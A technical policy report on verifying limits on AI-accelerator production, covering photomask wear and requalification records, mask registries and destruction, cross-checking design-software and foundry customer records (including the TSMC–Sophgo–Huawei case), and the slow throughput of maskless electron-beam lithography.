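Haze can also form underneath the pellicle. To wash the mask, staff have to remove the pellicle and its glue, then fit a new one, so a torn pellicle and a hazy mask lead to much the same work. Each wash may remove a little of the pattern. Nikon Precision's *Advanced Binary Film for 193 nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32 nm Node* reports that six cleans changed line widths on one mask film by less than 0.5 nanometres.

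The light itself can also thicken the pattern. Bartlau, Faure and Wagner (2013), in *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks*, an IBM patent, explain that 193-nanometre light and humid air oxidise the molybdenum silicide film that forms the pattern on many masks. The growth G depends on the total light dose D:

G = K√D

K depends on the film and the humidity. In dry air, Bartlau and colleagues saw no growth on one type of film even at 100 kilojoules per square centimetre (kJ/cm²). Where growth does occur, doubling it takes four times the dose. Standard cleaning doesn't remove the extra material, so the factory has to replace the mask. *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) still describes radiation damage as a serious issue.

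A well-kept mask can still last for years. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron said in 2024 that his company prints hundreds of thousands of wafers with one 193-nanometre mask, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV*.

### EUV masks

EUV masks have shorter lives. Carbon can build up on surfaces under EUV light, so ASML puts hydrogen at about a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure in its scanners to remove the carbon. The hydrogen also carries particles around the machine, and EUV light turns some of it into a reactive plasma.

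van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues (2019), in *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners*, measure contamination as the number of particles a mask picks up over 10,000 wafers. Three new particles in 750 wafers, for example, would be a rate of 40. ASML's target for production was less than one, and by 2019 its scanners were getting close. The light source works by firing a laser at tin droplets, so some particles may be tin, but the rate counts every particle regardless of its material. A single particle in the wrong place can ruin every die if the die fills the exposure field, as the largest accelerators do.

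A thin layer of ruthenium protects the mirror beneath the pattern. SUSS (2015), a maker of mask-cleaning machines, explains that oxygen can get through this layer during cleaning and turn the silicon underneath into silicon dioxide, which takes up more space and makes the ruthenium peel off. Hydrogen can also get through and raise blisters. Hayase, Ishida and colleagues tested this with an intense EUV beam in *Boosting blister formation on EUV masks by hydrogen and water vapor*. Pieces of finished masks blistered after 179 kJ/cm² in hydrogen, and after only 109 kJ/cm² with a trace of water vapour. A piece of unpatterned mask of a commercial design had no blisters after 986 kJ/cm².

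Estimates of how many cleans an EUV mask can survive vary widely. Dattilo, Dietze and Hsu (2016) wrote in *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects* that a mask without a pellicle was expected to withstand up to 100. According to Chen's *Mask Contamination*, Micron reported in 2025 that some patterns printed noticeably worse after 10 cleans. Micron also assumed that a mask would pick up one particle every 20,000 wafers. If the factory cleans the mask after each particle and retires it after 10 cleans, the mask lasts about 200,000 wafers, and Chen expects a busy factory to replace it about twice a year. In the 2024 survey that Scheid discussed, 45% of the experts thought that EUV masks without pellicles last less than 40% as long as 193-nanometre masks with pellicles.

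Pellicles should help, but they don't last long. In tests by a maker of EUV pellicles, one type broke after 5 hours of exposure and another, made of carbon nanotubes, lasted 13. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of Micron says that nanotube pellicles last fewer than 10,000 wafers and shatter inside the scanner when they fail. Aki Fujimura, on the same panel, says that an EUV pellicle may need replacing once a week. According to SemiWiki, TSMC was reluctant to use pellicles that cost more than $10,000 each and lasted three or four days.

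Micron doesn't use EUV pellicles because they slow its scanners too much, and memory chips have spare circuits that can make up for some defects. The lithographer Harry Levinson thinks the maker of an 800 mm² graphics chip would probably want a pellicle. AI accelerators may therefore need more pellicle changes than memory chips do.

### Requalification

Requalification is the inspection and test printing that a mask must pass to stay in use or return to it. *System and method for haze control in semiconductor processes* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2008), a patent application from Samsung's memory factory in Austin, Texas, describes it in unusual detail. The chemistry has changed since then, but the order of the steps should still be familiar to factory engineers today.

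When a new mask arrives, staff inspect it and use it to print three production lots. If the wafers are good, the mask goes into production and staff inspect it every 14 days. Software tracks how much light the mask has received and the time since its last clean. At 75% of the dose limit, the software flags the mask for cleaning. At 90% the cleaning becomes urgent, and above 100% the software locks the mask out of production. If the factory is too busy to release an overdue mask, staff inspect it for haze every day until they can clean it.

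The wafers can also show that a mask is dirty. A defect on the mask appears at the same place in every field, while random dirt lands in different places. Chen and colleagues found that scanning as few as 10 fields detected haze reasonably well. EUV factories use a similar combination of mask inspection and test printing, according to *Reticle qualification and re-qualification for EUV production today and in the future* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

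The table follows one mask through the process.

| Step | What the factory does | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reaches a date or dose limit, or finds a new repeating defect | The dose counter, with wafers and exposures |
| Inspection | Looks for dirt and damage on the mask | A dated image of the plate |
| Cleaning | Removes the pellicle and washes the mask | The number of cleans so far |
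| New pellicle | Fits a replacement and inspects again | The pellicle's serial number, if it has one |
| Test wafers | Prints one lot and checks it | A sample of what the mask actually prints |
| Return | Puts the mask back into production | The date, and the counter's reset to zero |
| Scrap | Withdraws a mask that fails | The reason and the final count |

The dose counter is the most valuable of these records because the software calculates the dose from the number of wafers and the exposures on each. But the counter resets to zero after every clean, so a registry would need a second counter that never resets, or at least the last reading before each reset.

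Suppose a mask has a limit of 20,000 wafers between cleans. It has been cleaned three times, and its counter shows 8,000 wafers since the last clean. If staff always clean masks at 75% to 100% of the limit, the mask has printed between 53,000 and 68,000 wafers. At 36 good accelerators per wafer, that 15,000-wafer difference is 540,000 accelerators. If inspectors also had the counter reading from just before each clean, they would know the exact total, provided nobody had altered the counter.

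The test lot would also help inspectors check that the mask prints the design registered under its code. They could keep one wafer from each test lot and compare a few areas with the registered layout. For a layer split across several masks, they would have to examine the wafer before the next mask printed over it.

Samsung's system also records the position of every harmless defect that a mask is known to repeat, so that staff don't investigate it again. Inspectors could use this list as a fingerprint for each copy of a mask. If a wafer lacks the defects listed for the copy that the factory says it used, a different copy may have printed it. Cleaning can remove defects, so the list would need updating after each requalification. A very good mask might also have too few defects to identify it.

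### Whether wear can reveal 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a factory secretly makes 100,000 accelerators, each filling an exposure field. A wafer has room for 60 dies, of which 60% work, so it yields 36 accelerators. The factory needs

100,000 / 36 ≈ 2,780 wafers

and each layer that takes a single exposure needs

2,780 × 60 ≈ 167,000 exposures.

A scanner running at 125 wafers an hour could print one of these layers in about 22 hours. The next table shows how many accelerators a mask could print before reaching each limit described above.

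| Limit | Wafers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Haze on a 193 nm mask, 65 nm process, 2008 | A few hundred | About 10,000 |
| Life of a nanotube EUV pellicle | Under 10,000 | Under 360,000 |
| One new particle on an EUV mask, Micron's assumption, 2025 | 20,000 | 720,000 |
| Ten cleans of an EUV mask, 20,000 wafers apart | 200,000 | 7.2 million |
| Whole life of a 193 nm mask at Micron, 2024 | Hundreds of thousands | At least 7.2 million |

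One mask set could easily finish the run, even with the haze problems of 2008, if the factory cleaned the affected masks several times. Based on the more recent figures, most of the masks would need no cleaning. A factory could exceed a production cap by several million accelerators before any mask wore out, so inspectors would learn little by waiting for it to order replacements.

The blister tests point the same way, although comparing them with production takes some assumptions. Suppose each exposure delivers 50 millijoules per square centimetre to the wafer, and 5% of the light that hits the mask gets that far. The optics concentrate the light from 16 cm² of mask onto 1 cm² of wafer, so each exposure gives the mask

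50 / (16 × 0.05) = 62.5 mJ/cm².

After 167,000 exposures the total is about 10 kJ/cm², roughly a tenth of the lowest dose that raised blisters.

Measuring smaller changes would not help much. A 193-nanometre mask might receive about 4 mJ/cm² per exposure, or 0.7 kJ/cm² over the whole run. Nikon Precision's article gives a change of less than 1.5 nanometres in line width after 100 kJ/cm². If that film followed the square-root rule, the secret run would widen a line by at most

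1.5 × √(0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.13 nanometres,

which is less than the width of an atom. A run of 200,000 accelerators would widen it by about 0.18 nanometres. Inspectors would have to detect a difference of 0.05 nanometres on a mask whose lines might have moved by several times as much during cleaning. The factory could also keep the air in its scanners dry and prevent most of the growth.

Wear on EUV masks would be no easier to interpret. SUSS's *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks* reports that reflectivity changed by an average of 0.04% per clean over 70 cleans. Inspectors might be able to use this change to count cleans, but the whole secret run could fit between two of them. Franke, Frommhold and colleagues, of the Belgian research institute imec, found that the line widths on the first 10 wafers depend on how the factory stored the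 mask beforehand, because air leaves contamination on the mask that EUV light then removes.

Wear could still expose a crude lie. If a factory said an EUV mask was new and inspectors found the marks of 30 cleans, they would have good reason to investigate. To catch subtler lies, they would need the dose counter and a sealed recorder to check it against, because the factory controls the counter.

Pellicles might provide a second, rougher count. A factory making 1.5 million accelerators would need about 42,000 wafers, and therefore at least five nanotube pellicles for each EUV mask that used them. For 20 EUV layers, it would need at least 100 pellicles, and inspectors could compare that number with the supplier's sales. The secret run of 100,000 accelerators might need only one pellicle per mask, or two if each lasted 13 hours. The sales records may not be independent either, because Semiconductor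 Engineering reports that TSMC is converting an old factory to make its own pellicle membranes.

A hidden mask set needs upkeep too. At Micron's assumed rate, 20 EUV masks would pick up about three particles in total over 2,780 wafers. The factory could skip inspections, but a particle in a bad place could ruin every accelerator printed after it landed. A careful cheater would therefore inspect the hidden masks, so treaty inspectors should collect records from the mask inspection and cleaning machines as well as from the scanners.

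### Duplicates and replacements

Micron keeps duplicates of its EUV masks so that its scanners can go on working during cleaning and inspection. Inspectors could estimate how many copies a factory needs. Suppose a mask works for 14 days and then spends 7 days in cleaning and requalification. It is available two-thirds of the time, so a layer that always occupies one scanner needs

1 × (14 + 7) / 14 = 1.5 masks,

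or two in practice. A layer that always occupies four scanners needs six. Few accelerators would keep even one scanner busy. The 42,000 wafers for 1.5 million accelerators would take about two weeks of printing per layer. One working copy and one spare should therefore be enough for most accelerators, with perhaps a third if the spare is old or the factory makes the chip on two sites. Phone processors sell in much larger numbers and could need more.

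These figures should guide questions rather than set a legal limit. A factory may order an extra copy because the mask shop is slow or the factory expects a rush of orders. But a copy without a registry entry or a working counter breaks the rules, even if the factory has a good commercial reason for owning it.

When a factory replaces a mask, the new mask should get its own entry, with the same commitment to the mask data unless the foundry has changed its corrections. The entry should name the old mask, the reason for replacing it and its final wafer count. Both masks may need to stay in use for a few weeks while the new one prints its test lots. Perhaps 30 days after the new mask is approved, the factory should either retire the old one or register it as a spare.

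Inspectors can then compare the stated reason for retiring a mask with its reported wafer count. Wear is plausible for an EUV mask that has printed 150,000 wafers and been cleaned nine times. If a factory says a mask wore out after 3,000 wafers, the mask may have been dropped, or it may have printed far more wafers than the factory reported. Inspectors should ask to see that mask before anyone destroys it.

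### Retiring a mask

A factory retires a mask when it costs more than it is worth, usually long before it stops printing. Suppose damage cuts the accelerator's yield from 60% to 30%. A company would replace the mask, but a cheater could still use it to make 100,000 accelerators from 5,560 wafers instead of 2,780. The registry should therefore treat a retired mask as a working one until someone destroys it.

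There seems to be no published procedure for retiring masks under outside inspection, so this one is a suggestion. The factory first changes the mask's status in the registry. Software blocks the mask from every scanner that day, and staff move it to a sealed cabinet. The factory then has a fixed time, such as 60 days, to decide whether to store the mask, destroy it or return it to the customer.

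**Storage for spare parts.** Makers of cars, aircraft and medical equipment may need replacement chips for decades, and new masks for an old process could be expensive or impossible to buy. The factory should be able to keep the original masks in sealed boxes, one set per box, and an inspector would check the seals once or twice a year. To use a set again, the factory would file the number of wafers it planned to print, and an inspector would open the box.

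The masks would need requalification first in any case, because haze crystals can keep growing in storage, according to Levenson, and EUV masks collect carbon and oxidise. Requalification would give inspectors time to check the pattern again, and they could reseal the box when the job was done. The case for long storage is weaker for accelerator masks, because owners usually replace accelerators with newer models. A treaty could require companies to make enough spares before they retire an accelerator's masks.

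Before a mask is destroyed, an inspector should confirm that it is the right one by comparing the plate with its stored fingerprint and checking a few random windows of the pattern. Otherwise the factory could put the registered code on a worthless plate, destroy that in front of the inspector and keep the real mask. If the factory has no suitable inspection machine, a mask shop could check the pattern.

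Staff would then strip off the pattern and crush the plate while the inspector watched. Crushing alone could leave fragments large enough to reveal a customer's circuits, and stripping alone would leave a plate that someone could coat and use again. The inspector could weigh the remains as a check, since a full set of 89 standard plates should weigh about 29 kg. The registry would record the serial numbers, the date and the names of the witnesses, and the customer would get a copy.

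Sending an inspector to watch the destruction of every mask would soon become expensive. Factories could instead keep retired masks under seal and destroy them in batches every month or two. For simple chips' masks, a sealed camera and an occasional surprise visit might be enough, but an inspector should always be present when accelerator masks are destroyed.

**Return to the customer.** A customer who paid for a mask set may want it back, perhaps to protect a design or to move production to another site. The registry should treat this as a shipment of working masks. Both sites would report every plate, and any plate missing after a few days would count as lost. If the masks went to another declared factory, they would keep their registry entries and wafer counts.

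A designer without a factory has little use for old masks. The treaty could therefore allow masks to be returned only to declared factories and approved storage sites, and every other customer would receive a certificate of destruction. If a customer wanted to keep one mask for a museum or a lobby, the factory could scratch through its circuit in front of an inspector before releasing it.

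## Testing the registry against design-industry records

The records described so far come from companies that make masks or use them to print chips, and a cheater may control several of those companies. Inspectors could look for outside evidence from the design stage. Hardly any company designs a leading chip alone. Other firms sell it software, license circuit designs to it and sometimes finish the layout. If those firms know of a chip that isn't in the registry, or have never heard of one that is, inspectors have reason to investigate.

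### What the suppliers know

Engineers design and check chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of it. Their programs must usually obtain a licence from a server before they start, and the server logs which tool ran, on which computer and when. The log normally stays with the customer, while the supplier keeps the contract, a list of the licence keys it issued and any requests for technical help.

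Heavy use of the final checking tools suggests that a tape-out is near, but the chip's name rarely appears in the log, and a project canceled in its last week leaves almost the same record. The supplier should at least know who its customer is. *Export Webinar* slides from the ESD Alliance (2026), the EDA industry's trade group, advise suppliers to screen customers before the first sale and keep screening them afterward.

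Downloads of a foundry's process design kit help narrow down which companies may be designing chips for that process. A company that downloads the kit for a 7-nanometre process is at least considering a 7-nanometre chip, though universities and curious engineers download kits too.

Licensors of ready-made circuit blocks know more. The circuit that connects a chip to high-bandwidth memory is difficult to design, so many companies license one. The licensor usually delivers it as a finished layout for one process at one foundry. Few kinds of chip need this block, so a delivery is good evidence that the customer is planning an accelerator or a similar chip. Some licensors also put a text tag in the layout, which the foundry can search for at tape-out. If the licence includes a royalty on each chip sold, the designer later reports its sales to the licensor, typically every quarter.

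Design-service firms complete the physical layout for other companies, deal with the foundry and often order the masks. Their tape-out invoices are close to proof that a design was sent for manufacture. But the foundry may list the design-service firm as its customer and know little about the company that will own the chips.

The foundry's customer file is the most complete record, containing the order, layout, sales forecast, payments and shipping addresses. The US foundry rule has made these files more uniform. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government for all the quarterly reports and customer-vetting forms that foundries had filed since May 2025.

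| Record | Who holds it | How close it comes to proving a tape-out | How long it probably lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA licence use | Mostly the designer | Shows design work | As long as the designer chooses |
| EDA contracts and keys | Software supplier | Shows who could have done the work | At least five years |
| Process design kit downloads | Foundry | Shows interest in a process | Several years |
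| Delivery of a memory interface | Block licensor | Shows a plan for a certain kind of chip | At least five years |
| Tape-out invoice | Design-service firm | Nearly proves it | At least as long as tax law requires |
| Order and layout | Foundry | Proves it | Probably the life of the product |
| Royalty report | Block licensor | Proves that chips were sold, months later | As long as the licensor can audit sales |

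The retention periods in the last column are partly guesswork, because companies seldom publish how long they keep such files. US export rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years. That is too short for a treaty, and ten years would be safer, because a chip can take two years to design and then sell for several more.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The best-documented case of a false customer is Sophgo, a Chinese design company affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since US sanctions took effect in September 2020. Some time after that, TSMC began making a 7-nanometre chip for Sophgo. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products, and the dies went to Huawei.

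In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched the design that Sophgo had ordered, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC itself alerted the US Department of Commerce after it received a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Ascend.

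Sophgo denied ever having done business with Huawei. Reuters could not establish how the die got into Huawei's processor, according to an October 2024 report in The Edge Malaysia. US lawmakers now describe Sophgo as Huawei's front company, but no public court case has tested that claim.

Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated the number of dies at nearly three million, while CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives two million. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs with two. At about 60 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take some 48,000 wafers. Dividing $500 million by that number gives about $10,400 a wafer, a plausible price for a 7-nanometre process. This is weaker support for the 2.9 million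 estimate than it seems, because the $500 million figure comes from the same analysts.

In October 2024, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, but that the Chinese foundry SMIC made most of the Ascend dies. Six months later, Patel and colleagues wrote instead that TSMC had made the vast majority. By then the US government, TechInsights and others had opened samples of both Ascend models and found TSMC dies in every one.

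TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in October 2024. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI chips made at 7 nanometres or finer. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei and issued its foundry rule. TSMC later dropped another customer, PowerAIR of Singapore, after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

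The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a fine of that size or more. The House Select Committee on China still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

Dies already delivered stayed in circulation after the orders stopped. A year later, TechInsights found more of them in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

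When new US rules took effect in November 2026, TSMC halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Previously, the company could clear certain Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical features. Now it also has to check the customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, even when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or Japan.

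### Which record could have caught it

A mask registry would have recorded the Sophgo chip correctly in almost every field, but it would have named the wrong customer. The masks presumably matched the layout, the declared factory made the chips, and the wafers carried the design Sophgo had submitted. Under a ban on AI chips, inspectors could still have stopped the order by examining the layout, since Heim says the design was plainly for AI. But if the treaty had given each country or company its own allowance, inspectors would have counted nearly three million dies against the wrong allowance.

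TSMC could probably have caught this earliest by checking its customer file. Tom's Hardware points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it hard and expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known company with ties to a maker of mining machines. TSMC knew all of this before it printed a wafer. The size of the order should have been another warning, because a small designer rarely has customers waiting for half a billion dollars' worth of a new chip.

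TSMC had some excuses. Sophgo was a real design company with AI chips of its own, so an order for another one was not absurd. The die may have fallen below the 50-billion-transistor warning level in US guidance at the time. Foundries also struggled to detect false statements about a chip's performance, according to a CSIS report co-written by a former TSMC lawyer. But foundries could at least have estimated the number of transistors, which standard checking software can do from the layout file, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

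A registry would compare each new layout with older ones from other customers, a check that TSMC's contracts may have ruled out. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 in 2019, before the sanctions. If the new die reused parts of that design, software might have found them at tape-out. Nobody has published such a comparison, and Huawei's engineers could have changed the layout enough to prevent a match.

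The EDA and circuit-block records might also have shown that Sophgo was not the designer. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the 910C was designed with well-known companies' tools. If so, logs of that work may exist under a name other than Sophgo's. Inspectors could have asked Sophgo for its licence logs for the months before tape-out and for the source of its memory interface, both of which an honest designer could produce in an afternoon.

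Memory sales would have given a later warning. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Sales records would have shown one Chinese company buying millions of AI dies without enough memory for them, while Huawei had the memory but no legal access to TSMC's dies. Huawei could have said that its dies came from SMIC, so inspectors would also have needed SMIC's production figures, and by then many of the dies would already have been in China.

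### The 2025 restrictions on design software

These checks depend on suppliers whose records inspectors can read, and governments have been giving Chinese companies reasons to find other suppliers. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell EDA software to China. It withdrew the requirement at the start of July as part of a trade truce, but Chinese designers had learned that Washington could cut off their tools just by writing to the suppliers.

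Narrower controls remain. A supplier needs an export licence if it knows that a customer will use its software to design an advanced chip for production in China, as the ESD Alliance told its members in June 2026. Certain tools for the newest kind of transistor have separate controls. Since December 2024, licence keys have been under the same controls as the software they unlock. Letting a customer run software over the internet on the supplier's own computers is not in itself an export, although downloading the program or the resulting technical data may be.

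Cloud use would suit treaty inspectors, because the supplier then holds the usage log and the customer cannot edit it.

Another US rule extended the trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The government suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to International Trade Insights. Such a rule requires software suppliers to find out who owns their customers, and verifying a treaty would require the same information.

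EDA suppliers' customer lists can be wrong in the same way as TSMC's. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, which had bought the software under another organisation's name. Some Cadence employees in China knew who the real buyer was. Inspectors should therefore check a supplier's customer list before relying on it, much as they would the foundry's.

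Chinese suppliers of chip-design software are growing from a small base. Empyrean, the largest, increased its revenue from about 0.8 billion yuan in 2022 to about 1.2 billion in 2024, still only a few per cent of Synopsys's revenue. The United States blacklisted Empyrean in December 2024. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had built tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. A treaty that included China would need records from Chinese suppliers on the same terms as from American ones. If it covered only the three large Western firms, it would miss a growing number of designs each year.

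### Matching the records

Most of the work in comparing these records would be matching project names. A project may have one code name at the designer, another at the design-service firm and a part number at the foundry. The simplest remedy is for the registry to issue a design number when a company first receives a process design kit, and for every supplier to put that number on its contracts, deliveries and invoices. Inspectors could then compare lists of numbers without learning much about unannounced products.

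The comparison should run in both directions. A tape-out invoice without a registry entry may mean an unregistered chip. A registry entry without the expected licences and deliveries may mean that the named company did not design the chip, as in the Sophgo case. Quantities should also be compared, because a royalty report on 500,000 chips does not match a factory record of 800,000.

Most gaps will have ordinary explanations. The table ranks the two most likely explanations for each gap, based on how the industry works rather than on any survey.

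| Gap | Likeliest innocent explanation | Next likeliest | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out invoice, no registry entry | A different project name | A factory outside the treaty | At once |
| Tape-out, no EDA licence in the designer's name | A parent or design-service firm holds it | In-house or open-source tools | Before the first wafer |
| Memory interface delivered, no tape-out | The chip is still in design | The company cancelled it | After 18 months |
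| Factory shipped more chips than royalties cover | Unsold stock | A flat fee instead of a royalty | After two quarterly reports |
| Customer sells no product that uses the chip | It uses the chips itself | The product is late | Six months after the first shipment |

Suppose licensors report 60 deliveries of memory interfaces over three years, and 38 match a registered tape-out. Of the other 22, nine went to companies that received them within the past 18 months and are still designing their chips. Five match a tape-out registered under a parent company's name. Four are updated versions of blocks the same customers already had, and two were for cancelled projects whose staff can show the paperwork. That leaves two deliveries, which a couple of inspectors could investigate in a week.

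One gap is weak evidence. Say that one design in 1,000 is illicit. An honest design has a 5% chance of leaving any given kind of record unmatched after the time limit, and an illicit one has an 80% chance. The probability that a design with one gap is illicit is then

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%.

With two gaps it rises to about 20%, and with three to about 80%. These figures come from invented inputs, but they suggest a sensible order of escalation. Inspectors could send a written question after one gap and ask for the underlying files after two. After three, they could visit the designer and keep the wafers at the factory until they had an answer.

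The calculation assumes the gaps are unrelated, but often they won't be. When a company changes its name, its registry entry may stop matching the records of the software supplier and the block licensor, and the royalty list, all at once. Inspectors should resolve changes of name and ownership before they count gaps, or they will spend much of their time visiting companies that have recently merged.

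A complete set of matching records can still mislead inspectors. Patel and colleagues allege that the Taiwanese design-service firm Faraday had memory stacks packaged beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die and shipped to China, where buyers could remove the memory and use it in AI processors. In that account, somebody really had designed, taped out and paid for the logic die, so every record would have matched. Inspectors would have had to ask why anyone would put such expensive memory next to such a simple chip.

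### Designs that leave few outside records

A company that copies design software illegally leaves no record of it with the supplier. CSIS thinks such software can very likely cross borders undetected, unlike chipmaking machines, which are heavy and need expert installation. Foundries could make copying riskier by requiring the final checking reports with each layout, which normally name the software tool and its version. Inspectors could then ask the supplier whether the designer had a licence for that tool. A cheater might forge the report or use another company's name, but that would give inspectors one more document to test.

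In-house tools are a more serious problem because they are legal and large chipmakers have always written some. If a government built a complete set of tools for its own designers, outside suppliers would have no licence records for those chips, and inspectors could learn nothing from the missing records. Inspectors could ask the designers to show their own tool logs and rerun a few checks on the registered layout. That would show that the tools worked on the chip, but inspectors would still have no independent record of who designed it.

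Parts of a chip built from open-source circuit blocks generate no royalty reports. Anyone can use the RISC-V instruction set to build a processor core without paying a licence fee, and free core designs are easy to find. Fewer reports are lost for accelerators, because a fast memory interface depends on the details of one manufacturing process, and free designs that work on a leading process are much harder to find. A designer could instead develop its own interface or, as Taalas did, design a chip without high-bandwidth memory.

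AI is making all of these routes easier. The ESD Alliance lists a 2026 presentation on a team of AI agents that automates parts of chip design and security checking. The best early warning in the Sophgo case was a complex chip coming from an obscure company, but this will become less suspicious as chip design takes fewer people. AI agents that write good software could also help a government replace the EDA tools it can't buy.

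An AI agent that tries hundreds of layouts with commercial tools will fill a licence log faster than an engineer would, but inspectors would find it harder to tell from the log when a design was nearly finished. They should rely less on the volume of software use and more on events that still happen once per chip, such as the delivery of a memory interface and the order for masks.

Someone has to send the layout to a foundry and pay for the wafers, however the engineers or agents produce it. If inspectors could examine only one outside record closely, they should choose the foundry's customer file for each large chip, including the owners behind the customer, the source of the money and the packaging plant that receives the wafers. At a state-owned foundry, that file may be as false as the registry entry, so inspectors would have to get the same facts from the bank, the packager and the memory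 supplier.

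## Chips made without photomasks

An electron beam can draw a circuit on a wafer directly from the layout file, without a mask. If a factory made an AI chip this way, the order would still appear in the foundry's customer file, but the mask registry would have no record of it. Direct writing is far too slow to replace masks in a factory that makes accelerators by the million. A more serious problem is a factory that uses masks for nearly every layer and a beam for one or two.

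### Why direct writing is slow

Before printing a layer, the factory coats the wafer with resist, a material that changes where light or electrons hit it. A scanner exposes a whole field through the mask, while a beam has to deliver the full dose (electric charge per unit of area) to one spot after another. The writing time is therefore at least

time = dose × written area / beam current.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²), one layer takes

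0.00003 × 707 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0106 coulombs.

A laboratory beam of 10 nanoamperes would need about 12 days to deliver that much charge. An EUV scanner prints more than 100 wafers an hour.

Engineers can make the resist only so sensitive, because electrons arrive at random and a smaller dose varies proportionally more. In *MAPPER*, Slot, Wieland and colleagues chose 30 µC/cm², which puts about 4,000 electrons into a square 45 nanometres wide. That number varies by about √4,000 ≈ 63, or 1.6%, which they considered acceptable. The same dose would put only about 480 electrons into a 16-nanometre square, so finer chips need a higher dose. The beam current is also limited, because electrons repel one another and blur the pattern. Slot and colleagues put the limit at about 0.2 microamperes per beam for 45-nanometre features.

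Faster machines therefore use many beams. The table applies the formula to four of them, again with half the wafer written.

| Machine | Total current | Dose | Shortest time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory beam | 10 nA | 30 µC/cm² | 12 days |
| Multibeam, 18 columns | 0.27 µA | 20 µC/cm² | 7.3 hours |
| IMS mask writer, 2016 | 1 µA | 100 µC/cm² | 9.8 hours |
| Mapper's 2008 design | 150 µA | 30 µC/cm² | 71 seconds |

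The second row is an estimate for a machine from the Californian company Multibeam. The number of columns comes from LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. The dose and the current of 15 nA per column come from *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)*, a 2012 paper by Multibeam engineers Liu, Tran and colleagues. The present machine may carry more current.

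Loading and aligning the wafer adds about two minutes per layer, which hardly matters here, but the number of layers does. A beam can draw in one pass a layer that would otherwise need several masks, so suppose that an accelerator with 89 masks takes 70 passes. The Multibeam machine would then need

70 × (7.3 hours + 2 minutes) ≈ 21 days

for a single wafer, even if it could draw fine enough features.

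### Mapper and Multibeam

The Dutch company Mapper made one of the most serious attempts to speed up direct writing. Its 2008 design had 13,000 beams and a target of at least ten wafers an hour. The beams needed about 100 trillion pixels of data a second, which would have been almost as hard to supply as the current.

Ten years later, *MAPPER* (Stegemann, 2018) described a machine with 65,000 beams at the French research institute CEA-Leti. The machine was approaching one wafer an hour and had drawn lines 40 nanometres wide. Mapper advertised more than 450 wafers a month, counting one layer per wafer, compared with fewer than 25 for an ordinary single-beam machine. It planned a version that would process more than 5,000 wafers a month.

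Mapper went bankrupt on 28 December 2018, before it could show whether the faster version would work. It had about 270 employees. Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet* (2018) attributes the bankruptcy to an acute shortage of cash, made worse when the Dutch government called in its loans. ASML bought Mapper's patents and other intellectual property and offered most of the staff jobs on its own projects (ASML, 2019).

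Multibeam still sells machines. The company's *Our Products* lists a typical speed of one to two wafers an hour per writing chamber, with up to three chambers per machine. The machine can print isolated features as narrow as 30 nanometres and densely packed ones as narrow as 50, while a standard EUV scanner can print 13. LaPedus says the machine isn't really meant for leading-edge logic or memory. Its main uses are packaging, photonics, quantum devices and chip identification.

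The advertised speed is probably for a sparse pattern. At the current and dose in the table, writing 5% of a wafer takes about 44 minutes. Loading brings that to 46 minutes, or 1.3 wafers an hour. Writing half the wafer takes about seven hours.

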